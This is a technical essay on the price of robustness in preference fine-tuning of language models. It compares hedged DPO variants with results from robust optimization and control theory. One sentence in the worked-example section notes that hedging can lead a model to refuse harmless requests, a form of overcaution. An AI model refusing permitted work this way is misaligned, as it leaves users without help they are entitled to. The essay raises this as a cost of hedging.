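# The price of robustness in preference fine-tuning of language models

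## What preference fine-tuning optimizes, and what a hedge costs

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of training that begins after a language model has learned to continue text. People, or another model standing in for them, compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer, and training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. This stage greatly affects how useful a model is. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3. Raters preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model.

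The comparisons can be misleading, however. Labelers make mistakes, groups of people want different things, and the eventual users may differ from the labelers. A developer can hedge by training the model to do as well as possible under the worst plausible version of people's preferences, but this may make the model worse on the preferences the developer expects. Operations researchers call this loss the price of robustness, after *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004), which examines how much of the best expected result a planner gives up for a plan that still works when the data change.

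### From comparisons to a trained model

A single training example has three parts: a prompt $x$, the answer $y_w$ that the labeler preferred, and the answer $y_l$ that the labeler rejected. To learn from such pairs, a developer needs some account of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every answer has a hidden reward $r^*(x,y)$ and that only the gap between two rewards affects the choice:

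$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

When two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by 1, the one with the higher reward has a 73% chance, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer doesn't change these probabilities, so the zero of the reward scale is arbitrary.

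The older route to a finished model has two steps. First the developer trains a reward model $r_\phi$, which scores answers, by making the recorded choices as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Then the developer trains the policy $\pi$, which is the language model seen as a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy should earn high scores without moving far from the model it started as, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

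$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The number $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty is there to keep the policy among answers on which the reward model is accurate and to stop it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

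The same paper showed how to skip the reward model. The KL-penalized objective has a known solution. The best policy takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging that solution expresses the reward in terms of the policy, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two rewards, the prompt term cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs directly:

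$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)\big], \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $s(y)$ is the reward written in terms of the policy, without the prompt term. The difference inside $\sigma$, called the margin, grows as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as the baseline. Each update gives more weight to pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order.

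### Where the training target can go wrong

These formulas average over one set of comparisons, on the assumption that the result is what people want. Four faults can make that assumption false, and a hedge against one may give no protection against the others.

Preference labels can be wrong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on the method, observed that its comparisons had no clearly correct choice, especially when the two answers were similar, and that agreement was low. Ouyang and colleagues' training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the Bradley-Terry model accounts for people splitting over answers of nearly equal quality. Labels do damage when they are wrong more often than the reward gap can explain, for instance because the labeler was tired or lacked expertise. DPO is particularly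 vulnerable to flipped labels because its loss gives a large weight to pairs where the policy's ranking contradicts the label, even when the label is the one that's wrong.

Disagreement between groups is a different problem, since every label may be correct for the person who gave it. More data averages away random mistakes but does not reconcile two groups who want opposite things. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* that a single model fitted to the pooled comparisons will mostly follow the majority.

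Users' preferences after release can also differ from those in the training data. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, attribute such shifts to geography, demography, language and changing social trends. They simulated one with GPT-2, a small model, and a reward that mixed fear and anger. The training preferences favored fear, and the test preferences moved step by step toward anger. Plain DPO did best when the test mixture was close to the training mixture, but its performance dropped sharply as the two diverged, while that of their hedged versions stayed roughly level. It is less clear how often real users differ this much from labelers. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers who had supplied no training data preferred the new model at about the same rate as those who had, but cautioned that broader groups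 of users might not.

The last fault can arise even when the preference labels are clean, everyone agrees and nothing changes after release. The reward model was trained on a limited range of answers, most of them typical of the starting model. As training moves the policy outside that range, the scores become less reliable, and the policy drifts toward answers that the reward model scores too highly. This failure is known as reward over-optimization.

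### The hedge and its price as formulas

Let $P$ be the nominal preferences, meaning those the developer expects, and let $V(\pi, Q)$ be the average value of a policy's answers to people whose preferences follow some other distribution $Q$. To hedge, the developer first fixes an uncertainty set, the collection of preference distributions to guard against. Xu and colleagues use all distributions within a distance $\rho$ of the nominal one:

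$$\mathcal{U}(\rho) = \{\,Q : D(Q,P) \le \rho\,\}$$

The number $\rho$ is the radius, and $D$ is some measure of distance between distributions. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) then chooses the policy whose worst result within the set is best:

$$\pi_\rho = \arg\max_\pi \; \min_{Q \in \mathcal{U}(\rho)} V(\pi, Q)$$

Papers on DPO usually state the problem with a loss in place of a value, so that the policy minimizes and the imagined adversary maximizes. At radius zero the set contains only $P$, and $\pi_0$ is the ordinary unhedged policy. The price of robustness compares the two policies on the expected preferences:

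$$\text{price}(\rho) = V(\pi_0, P) - V(\pi_\rho, P)$$

Schwientek, Teichert and colleagues (2025), in *On Computing and Pricing of Adjustable Robust Chemical Process Designs*, also define the price of robustness as the performance a robust design loses in the nominal scenario. Much of the literature uses a ratio instead, according to *Algorithm Engineering in Robust Optimization* (2015). A ratio of reward scores would be meaningless because their zero point is arbitrary.

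That paper also objects that the price by itself gives a rather pessimistic picture, since it counts what a robust solution costs and leaves out what it saves when conditions turn out badly. The remedy is to report the price next to the gain in the worst case:

$$\text{gain}(\rho) = \min_{Q \in \mathcal{U}(\rho)} V(\pi_\rho, Q) - \min_{Q \in \mathcal{U}(\rho)} V(\pi_0, Q)$$

Both numbers depend on the shape of the set as well as its size. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that in robust DPO the choice of set determines which shifts the training protects against, and that a distance between texts may not match what people regard as similar. If the set is the wrong shape, increasing its radius can raise the price of robustness without adding useful protection.

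### A worked example

Suppose a model can give one of three answers to a question. 80% of its users value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0, and the other 20% value A at 0 and B at 1. Everyone values a bland answer, C, at 0.7. With these expected shares of users, the average value is 0.8 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.7 for C, so an unhedged policy gives A.

Now suppose the minority's share might rise to 40%. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) measures such shifts by total variation distance. With two groups, this is the change in one group's share, so the radius here is 0.2. A is worth 0.6 under its least favorable mix, and B is worth less than that at every mix in the set. C is still worth 0.7, so it is the robust choice. Choosing C instead of A lowers the value at the expected shares from 0.8 to 0.7, so the price of robustness is 0.1. It also raises the worst-case value from 0.6 to 0.7, a gain of 0.1.

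The robust policy stops giving A once the radius exceeds 0.1, which corresponds to a possible minority share of 30%. At that radius, A's worst-case value, which is 0.8 minus the radius, falls to 0.7. Below it, the policy still gives A, so hedging changes nothing and the price of robustness is zero. Just above it, the price jumps to its full 0.1 while the gain is still close to zero. The price then stays fixed as the gain grows with the radius, so a developer gets the worst trade-off by setting the radius slightly above 0.1.

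Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2025), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, graph the same situation with the radius on one axis and worst-case performance on the other. Each decision is a line, with its nominal performance as the starting point and its sensitivity to error as the slope. A starts higher and slopes down, while C starts lower and stays flat.

Whether C is worth choosing depends on how likely the shift is, which the max-min objective does not include. If the minority's share will be either 20% or 40%, C has the higher expected value only when the chance of 40% is above one half. A policy that gives A half the time and C half the time is worth 0.75 at the expected shares and 0.65 in the worst case. Compared with always giving A, it loses half as much at the expected shares as always giving C would, and gains half as much in the worst case.

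The example also works only if everyone must get the same answer. If the prompt identified the user's group, the model could give A to the majority and B to the minority, and no one would need C. Ramesh and colleagues do add the user's group to the prompt, but they concede that optimizing for the worst-served group may still be too conservative and lower average performance. A hedge can also lead a model to refuse harmless requests, because refusal is the extreme form of a bland answer.

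### The alignment tax is a different loss

The price of robustness is different from the "alignment tax", a common term for the capability that a model loses through alignment training of any kind, hedged or not. Ouyang and colleagues used the term when their fine-tuned models did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. They removed much of the loss, without lowering labelers' ratings, by mixing updates on the original pretraining text into the fine-tuning.

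Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, define the tax as $C(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - C(\pi)$, where $C$ is the average score on general benchmarks and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model. The price of robustness instead compares two fine-tuned policies, measured on the expected preferences. Plain DPO therefore has a price of zero by definition, but it can still carry a tax. Kim and colleagues grouped preference pairs by how much the two answers differed in length, on the theory that a large difference pushes the model further from its starting point. Training on the lowest-risk group lowered general ability by 0.38 points, while training on a higher-risk group lowered it by 1.77.

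The size of the tax varies widely, even within one model. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with a form of DPO and tested it on three tasks involving financial filings. Accuracy fell by 0.55 points on extracting fields from a passage, 3.52 points on writing structured tool calls, and 30 points on sorting queries into five categories. Most of the preferred answers in the training data were around 200 words long, but the sorting task requires a single label. Yuan notes the pattern but does not claim it is the cause.

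Averages can hide losses as well. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of Google's Gemma 4 (31B) on 121,305 language items. The post-trained version failed 14.5% of them that the base version had solved, and solved 2.9% that the base version had failed. The loss rate was 8.0% in the best-resourced languages and 25.4% in the least-resourced. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which moves alignment training into the pretraining stage, reports a mild drop of 2 to 4 points in average benchmark scores.

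The tax can be negative, so *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) discusses "taxes/bonuses". On one set of evaluations, a prompt designed to elicit helpful, honest and harmless behavior made smaller models worse but made models with 13 and 52 billion parameters noticeably better.

### Why the price can be negative

In theory, the price of robustness cannot be negative. If $\pi_0$ is the best possible policy for the expected preferences, no other policy can do better on them. Real training never finds that policy, because it fits a finite sample of comparisons, some of them wrong. A policy can fit the sample closely while doing worse on the population the sample came from. A hedge can reduce this overfitting.

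On any single pair, the DPO loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so the ideal margin is infinite, even if the pair is mislabeled. Jian and Yang show that if an adversary may flip a fraction $\rho$ of the labels, with $\rho$ between zero and one half, the best margin becomes $\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}$, which is about 2.9 when $\rho$ is 5%. At that margin, the policy treats the preferred answer as 95% likely to be the better one, and a larger margin no longer lowers the loss. The policy therefore learns less from any one label, including the wrong ones.

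Jian and Yang's method, TPO, hedges simultaneously against changes in the mix of groups, the wording of prompts and the preference labels. Their experiments include all three outcomes: a real trade-off, a badly chosen hedge, and a hedge with no measurable downside. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, on simulated emotion preferences. Accuracy is the share of test pairs that the policy ranks correctly, and the worst case is the worst-served group when all three kinds of change happen together. WDPO is one of Xu and colleagues' hedged versions of DPO, and Dr.DPO is a method designed for noisy preference data.

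| Method | Accuracy on expected preferences (%) | Price (points) | Worst-case accuracy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, unhedged | 86.87 | – | 76.40 | – |
| WDPO | 84.87 | 2.00 | 78.76 | 2.36 |
| Dr.DPO | 84.81 | 2.06 | 75.22 | −1.18 |
| TPO | 86.95 | −0.08 | 79.94 | 3.54 |

WDPO provides protection at a price. Dr.DPO has about the same price but leaves the worst-served group slightly worse off, which is less surprising given that its hedge targets noise and this test changes much else. TPO's price of −0.08 is too small to distinguish from zero. These results also depend on the model. WDPO was a fair trade-off on the first model, but on LLaMA-3.2-1B its price was 1.22 points and it lowered worst-case accuracy by 1.45.

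Other evidence also suggests that some hedges sacrifice little performance. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026), which hedges against errors in rankings of several answers, reports that its correction largely preserves performance when the labels are clean. Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a hedged DPO. Its score on an instruction-following test rose from 0.62 to as much as 0.75, while its score on a multistep reasoning test fell from 0.44 to 0.36 or lower. Those benchmarks measure capability, so the results are better evidence about the alignment tax than about the price of robustness.

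Still, a negative price can't be counted on. Gotoh and colleagues, reviewing robust optimization in general, conclude that a hedged solution can beat the unhedged one on new data, but is not guaranteed to, and that any advantage is likely to be small.

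## What robust optimization and robust control say about the cost of hedging

Operations researchers and control engineers have studied for decades how much performance hedging sacrifices. Their results help explain when this loss is small, when it is large, and when it is unavoidable.

### A budget for how much can go wrong

Bertsimas and Sim's 2004 paper considers a planner who chooses quantities $x_j$ to maximize a total value, subject to a limit such as $\sum_j a_j x_j \le b$. The planner knows each of the $n$ coefficients $a_j$ only to within $\pm\hat a_j$. Allen Soyster's fully cautious solution, proposed in 1973, requires the plan to respect the limit even if every coefficient takes its worst value at once. Such a plan never exceeds the limit, but it gives up value to guard against a very unlikely coincidence.

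Bertsimas and Sim instead gave the imagined adversary a budget, $\Gamma$. For a whole-number budget, the plan must respect the limit whenever at most $\Gamma$ coefficients take their worst values:

$$\sum_j a_j x_j + \max_{|S|\le \Gamma}\; \sum_{j\in S}\hat a_j |x_j| \;\le\; b$$

Here $S$ is the set of coefficients the adversary perturbs. A budget of zero gives the unhedged plan, and a budget of $n$ gives Soyster's plan.

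Even if more than $\Gamma$ coefficients are wrong, the plan usually stays within the limit because some errors offset others. If the errors in the $n$ uncertain coefficients are independent and symmetric, the probability of breaking the limit is at most $\exp(-\Gamma^2/2n)$. The total error grows only with the square root of $n$, so the planner can guard against a smaller share of the coefficients as $n$ increases. Under a sharper version of the bound, a planner who accepts a 1% risk needs a budget $\Gamma$ of about 34 for 200 uncertain coefficients (17% of them) and about 105 for 2,000 (5%).

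In their knapsack experiment, the task was to choose the most valuable load from 200 items without exceeding a weight limit of 4,000. Each item had an expected weight between 20 and 29, and its true weight could differ from that by 10%. The best unhedged load was worth 5,592 but had about an even chance of being too heavy. Soyster's fully protected load was worth 5,283, or 5.5% less. With a budget of about 37, the load was worth only 1.54% less than the unhedged one, and its chance of being too heavy was at most 0.57%. Full protection gave up about another 4% of the value to remove that remaining risk.

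These odds depend on the errors being independent. If a faulty scale left every item 10% heavier than recorded, the errors would all be in the same direction and the hedged load would fail. Preference data can contain both kinds of error. A tired labeler's slips are close to independent, but errors caused by a taste for long answers that most labelers share are not, and a hedge designed for random slips would offer little protection against them.

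### Why a small hedge is often cheap

Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2017), in *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models*, found a similar pattern in problems with smooth, concave rewards. They let an adversary change the data distribution but charged it for moving away from the observed one. With $\delta$ as the amount of robustness, the worst-case objective is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}[f] - c\,\delta\,\mathrm{Var}[f]$$

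where $f$ is the reward and $c$ is a constant that depends on how the adversary pays. A small hedge therefore works like a penalty on variance. A decision whose reward varies widely is fragile, because a small error in the probabilities of extreme outcomes can change its average a lot.

Hedging lowers the average reward only slightly because the average is nearly flat around its maximum. A small step away from the maximum lowers the average in proportion to the square of the step. Variance usually isn't at its minimum there, so the same step reduces it in direct proportion to the step's size. In one of the paper's examples, an investment portfolio chosen from 50 months of data on 10 assets, hedging cut the variance of the investor's utility by 42% and lowered its average by 0.07%.

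Larger hedges are less attractive. In the experiments, each further increase in $\delta$ lowered the average by more and reduced the variance by less, with the variance reductions approaching zero. Gotoh and colleagues also warn against the common shortcut of making the uncertainty set large enough to contain the true distribution with 90%, 95% or 99% confidence. In the portfolio example, those levels produced very conservative solutions.

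In the earlier example of answers A, B and C, the price of robustness instead jumped, because the policy put all its weight on one answer. A KL penalty smooths the choice. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the starting model gives each answer a one-third chance, the unhedged policy gives A 73% of the time and C 27%. Its value falls by 0.73 for each unit increase in the minority's share.

| Radius | Chance of giving A | Sensitivity to the minority's share | Price, on the KL-penalized objective |
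|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 0.73 | – |
| 0.05 | 62% | 0.62 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 50% | 0.49 | 0.013 |

Halving the radius from 0.10 to 0.05 keeps nearly half of the reduction in sensitivity and lowers the price of robustness by more than three quarters. This calculation assumes that training finds the exact optimum, which real fine-tuning does not.

### Optimal on average, or safe in the worst case

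In control engineering, the decision is a controller, a rule that uses sensor readings to keep correcting the motion of a system such as an aircraft. A linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller gives the best average performance when the disturbances are random. An H-infinity controller is designed for the most damaging disturbance of limited strength.

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation*, write the two objectives side by side. Let $z_t$ combine the system's error and the control effort at time $t$. Over a long run of $T$ steps, the costs of a controller $K$ are

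$$\text{average: } \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\sum_t \|z_t\|^2\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{worst case: } \frac{1}{T}\max_{\|\delta\|^2\le T\varepsilon}\sum_t \|z_t\|^2$$

where $w$ is random noise and $\delta$ is now a disturbance that an adversary chooses, with average power of at most $\varepsilon$.

They then studied a controller that faces both at once, where the adversary is penalized $\gamma^2$ for each unit of disturbance energy, so a larger $\gamma$ means a weaker adversary. When the controller can measure the system's full state, the price of robustness shrinks in proportion to $1/\gamma^4$ once $\gamma$ is large. Since $1/\gamma^2$ acts as the amount of robustness, the price again grows with the square of that amount.

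The performance lost to robustness also depends on the system. The loss tends to be larger when the controls have little influence over some part of the motion, or when the sensors provide little information about it. In simulations where both were true, the effects compounded. A language model that cannot identify which group a user belongs to has a similar limitation.

### The average-case optimum may have no safety margin

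LQG control shows how fragile a solution can be when it is optimal for the expected conditions. If a controller measures the full state directly, the average-case optimum has a guaranteed margin, meaning that the system stays stable even if the control signal is only a little over half as strong as intended, or many times stronger. Real controllers usually have to estimate the state from noisy sensors, so LQG adds the best available estimator. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) reports that no guaranteed margin remains when the controller relies on this estimate.

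The proof is a counterexample with two state variables. Let $m$ be the true strength of the controls divided by the strength that the model assumes, so that $m=1$ means the model is right. The system can be stable only if

$$1 + (1-m)\,d\,f > 0, \qquad f = 2+\sqrt{4+q}, \qquad d = 2+\sqrt{4+\sigma}$$

Here $q$ is the weight the designer puts on errors relative to control effort, and $\sigma$ is the intensity of the random disturbance. Each controller is exactly optimal for its own model, but with both parameters set to 1, the system becomes unstable if the controls are about 6% stronger than expected. With both set to 1,000, an error of 0.09% is enough. A similar condition limits how weak the controls may be.

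Engineers had sometimes raised $q$ or $\sigma$ as an informal way to make a design less sensitive, but in this example doing so shrinks the margin. Doyle concluded that designers must test the margins of each LQG design. His result doesn't show that robustness requires a large sacrifice in performance. Similarly, a developer can't infer from a model's high score on the expected preferences how it will do when preferences shift.

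### When a trade-off is unavoidable

Some feedback systems do have a strict trade-off. Hendrik Bode derived the basic result while studying amplifiers in the 1940s. Let $L$ describe how a signal changes on one trip around the feedback loop. The sensitivity function, $S = 1/(1+L)$, compares the size of a disturbance with feedback to its size without. At frequencies where $|S|$ is below 1, feedback suppresses disturbances, and where it is above 1, feedback amplifies them. In the form given by Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin (1997), in *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control*, the Bode sensitivity integral is

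$$\int_0^\infty \ln|S(j\omega)|\,d\omega \;=\; \pi\sum_i \mathrm{Re}(p_i)$$

where $\omega$ is frequency and $j$ is the square root of −1. The $p_i$ are the unstable poles of $L$, and their real parts are the rates at which unstable motions would grow without feedback. If there are none, the integral is zero.

This version applies to a linear, time-invariant loop with one input and one output. The loop must be stable with feedback on, and $L$ must fall at least as fast as $1/\omega^2$ at high frequencies. A slower fall is enough if the loop has a time delay.

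The trade-off arises because feedback suppresses a disturbance by sending back an opposing signal, which takes time to arrive. When $L$ falls as $1/\omega^2$, the lag at high frequencies approaches half a cycle, so the opposing signal arrives nearly in step with the disturbance and makes it larger.

A contour integral shows why the two effects balance exactly. Take a loop with no unstable poles, and treat $\ln S$ as a function of a complex variable $s$:

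1. $S$ has no zeros or poles in the right half of the complex plane, so $\ln S$ has no singularities there. By Cauchy's theorem, its integral around a closed path in that region is zero.
2. Choose a path that runs along the imaginary axis, where $s=j\omega$, and returns along a semicircle of very large radius $R$.
3. On the semicircle, $\ln S$ is close to $-L$, whose size is at most about $1/R^2$. The semicircle's length is $\pi R$, so its contribution vanishes as $R$ grows.
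4. The integral along the axis must therefore be zero too. The imaginary part of $\ln S$ cancels between positive and negative frequencies, which leaves the integral of $\ln|S|$.

An unstable pole of $L$ is a zero of $S$, where $\ln S$ has a singularity. The integration path must go around it, which adds the positive term on the right-hand side, so an unstable system must amplify more than it suppresses.

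For a stable system, reducing disturbances to a tenth of their size over a band 1 radian per second wide creates an area of $-\ln 10$, or about −2.3. The compensating amplification is a factor of 1.3 if it is spread evenly over the next 9 radians per second, and 3.2 if it is spread over only 2. In principle, a designer could make the amplification harmless by spreading it thinly over an infinite range, but Seron and colleagues show that practical limits on bandwidth prevent this. If $L$ has to be small above some frequency, little of the compensation can happen there, so most of it must form a peak below that frequency.

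Bode's sensitivity integral depends on how quickly the loop gain falls at high frequency. If the gain falls only as $1/\omega$, the integral has an additional negative term (Frazzoli, 2011, *Lecture 16*). For example, the loop $L = K/(s+1)$ with positive $K$ suppresses disturbances at every finite frequency.

Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, compares control design to digging a ditch, since the dirt always has to go somewhere. His main example is the X-29, a research aircraft with forward-swept wings that was too unstable to fly without automatic control. Its unstable pole was at 6 radians per second, and he judged the hardware reliable up to about 40. From these numbers, he calculated that the peak of $|S|$ could not be lower than about 1.75. A realizable version of that design had a phase margin (the extra lag a loop can tolerate) of 35 degrees, but the military specification required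 45. Several teams had looked for a better controller without success, and the aircraft flew under a relaxed specification.

*Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* (Grauer, 2025) rechecked the analysis for NASA. It confirmed the general insights and numerical values but disputed the reasons for the 40-radian limit. Stein had attributed the limit partly to bending of the airframe, which actually started at about 70. Using 70 in the same formula lowers the minimum peak substantially, to about 1.4. The conservation law is exact, but the minimum peak calculated from it is only as reliable as the assumptions about the hardware.

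### Guarding against errors that cannot happen

A hedge can also be costly because it guards against impossible errors. Suppose that a system has two uncertain parts. The error in the second part affects the first with a strength of 10, and nothing else connects them. In matrix form,

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 10 \\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} \delta_1 & 0 \\ 0 & \delta_2\end{pmatrix}$$

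where $M$ describes the connections and $\Delta$ the errors. Assuming that $M$ and the possible errors are stable, the system can become unstable only if $\det(I - M\Delta)$ reaches zero. Here the determinant is always 1, so the system stays stable however large $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are.

If the designer ignores this structure and allows any matrix $\Delta$ up to a certain size, the set includes an error that carries a signal from the first part back to the second. That closes a loop, and an error of only 0.1 can make the system unstable. A designer who relies on this test will weaken the controller to protect against a connection that doesn't exist. Doyle's structured singular value, introduced in 1982, avoids the problem because it is based on the smallest destabilizing error among those with the right structure. It is hard to compute exactly for large systems, so engineers usually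 work with upper and lower bounds.

For example, in one of the X-29 models that Grauer examined, the peak of $|S|$ was 2.7, which guarantees a phase margin of only about 21 degrees. The actual margin was 35 degrees. The guarantee is lower because it covers simultaneous errors in strength and timing, while the phase margin covers errors in timing alone. If both can occur at once, the higher number overstates the timing error the aircraft can tolerate. Adding structure to an uncertainty set reduces the performance lost to hedging, but this is safe only if the real errors have that structure.

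Even uncertainty sets that allow the same outcomes can give different hedges. *Worst-case sensitivity* (Gotoh et al., 2020) shows that DRO with a small radius trades average loss against a measure of the losses' spread, and that the uncertainty set determines which measure. It is the variance for the smooth penalties in the paper's portfolio example, but for total variation distance it is the gap between the best and worst possible outcomes, however rare. With total variation, a single extreme example could therefore have a large influence on training.

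### Between the average and the worst case

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lets a designer choose how much of the bad tail to consider. It is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that it can be written as a simple minimization:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\ell) = \min_c\; \Big\{ c + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\ell - c,\,0)\big]\Big\}$$

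The best $c$ is the loss at the edge of the tail, and the second term adds the average excess beyond it. CVaR equals the average loss at $\alpha=1$ and approaches the worst-case loss as $\alpha$ approaches zero.

CVaR is also a form of DRO, in which the adversary can reweight the cases but cannot multiply the probability of any case by more than $1/\alpha$. In the earlier example, $\alpha = 2/3$ lets the adversary raise the minority's share from 20% to 30%, which is again the switching point. Answers A and C both average 0.7 over the worst two-thirds of users, and C is better for any smaller $\alpha$.

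A CVaR setting is often easier to explain than a radius, because $\alpha$ is a share of cases. But it doesn't separate real bad cases from mislabeled examples, which may be common among the highest losses. Control engineers have other intermediate options, such as risk-sensitive control, which puts extra weight on high losses. Another alternative is minimax regret, which compares each policy with the best one for the same preferences.

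### What carries over to language models

The shape of the uncertainty set also matters in fine-tuning, because robust preference training solves the same kind of max-min problem. If the set allows every group's preferences to reverse at once, it includes populations that no developer expects to serve, but if it allows only the mix of groups to change, it misses any bias that all the labelers share. The result that small hedges sacrifice little performance is less certain to carry over, because it requires a smooth problem and a solution close to the optimum, and training a neural network on finite data may meet neither condition.

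Bode's integral does not carry over to preference fine-tuning. It is a theorem about linear feedback loops, and its proof depends on how those loops respond at different frequencies. Users and prompts have no corresponding frequency axis, and there is no known quantity that fine-tuning must conserve across them. Probabilities must sum to one, so making one answer to a prompt more likely makes others less likely, but this does not fix the total quality of the answers.

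The experiments described earlier are also evidence against a simple conservation law for accuracy. Bode's integral has the same value for every controller that stabilizes a given system, including badly designed ones. In Jian and Yang's test on Qwen2.5-0.5B, by contrast, TPO beat Dr.DPO both on the expected preferences and in the worst case. Some theorems establish trade-offs for classifiers, but under specific assumptions about the data. A developer whose hedged model loses quality therefore can't assume the loss was unavoidable.

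Control theory also suggests ways to reduce the performance lost to hedging without changing the hedge itself. Seron and colleagues describe an inverted pendulum, a pole balanced on a moving cart. No estimator can work well if it has to infer the pole's angle from the cart's position, so they recommend measuring the angle directly. The counterpart in a language model might be to ask the user a clarifying question, which could remove the need for a bland answer that suits everyone.

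## Hedging against wrong or shifted preference data

Several research groups have built hedged versions of DPO, which differ mainly in what an imagined adversary may change: the weight of each recorded comparison, the wording of the text, or the preference label.

### Giving more weight to high-loss comparisons

KLDPO, one of two methods from Xu and colleagues, defines its uncertainty set by KL divergence. Plain DPO gives each of the $n$ comparisons in the training data a weight of $1/n$. In KLDPO, the adversary chooses new weights that make the average loss as large as possible without moving further than the radius from equal weights. The solution is

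$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/\tau)}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the DPO loss on comparison $i$. The temperature $\tau$ falls as the radius grows, so a larger radius concentrates the weight on the comparisons with the highest losses.

Xu and colleagues fix $\tau$ rather than the radius, so the size of the set changes during training. At the start, every margin is zero, so every comparison has the same loss and KLDPO behaves like DPO. Later the weights can become very unequal. With $\tau$ at 0.005, a value they used on their largest model, a comparison gets 7.4 times the weight of one whose loss is 0.01 lower.

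This adversary can only reweight comparisons already in the data. If 10% of the labels favor short answers, it can raise their share, but if every label favors long answers, no reweighting produces a population that prefers short ones.

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanovic, 2025) instead uses total variation distance, both for DPO and for the older approach with a separate reward model. According to Xu and colleagues, the paper's theory guarantees that the optimization converges, but gives no guarantee of how close the learned policy comes to the ideal hedged one when data is limited. Total variation sets are also sensitive to extreme examples. At a radius of 0.1, an adversary limited to recorded comparisons could put about 10% of the total weight on the comparison with the highest loss, which is dangerous if its label is wrong.

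### When a high loss means a wrong label

A comparison can have a high loss because the policy hasn't learned it yet or because the label is wrong. KLDPO raises its weight in both cases. Dr. DPO, which Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, designed for noisy data, lowers it in both. The Dr. DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \exp(-\ell_i/\beta')\Big)$$

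A smaller $\beta'$ discounts high-loss comparisons more strongly, while a very large one makes the objective approach standard DPO. At the default of $\beta'=1$, the term $\exp(-\ell_i)$ is the probability that the policy's margin assigns to the recorded choice. Dr. DPO then maximizes the average of these probabilities, while DPO maximizes the average of their logarithms. A single label that the policy strongly contradicts can make DPO's average arbitrarily low, but it can lower Dr. DPO's by at most $1/n$.

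The table shows the effect on a batch of three comparisons. The policy ranks the first pair in the same order as the label (a margin of 2), ranks the second pair's responses equally (a margin of 0), and ranks the third pair in the opposite order to the label (a margin of −2). Each number in the table is the comparison's share of the total weight in the next training update, including the extra weight that DPO itself gives to pairs the policy ranks in the opposite order to the label.

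| Margin | DPO | KLDPO, $\tau=1$ | Dr. DPO, $\beta'=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 2% | 23% |
| 0 | 33% | 12% | 54% |
| −2 | 59% | 87% | 23% |

Most of KLDPO's update comes from the third comparison, which is the most informative one if its label is right but trains the model on an error if the label is wrong.

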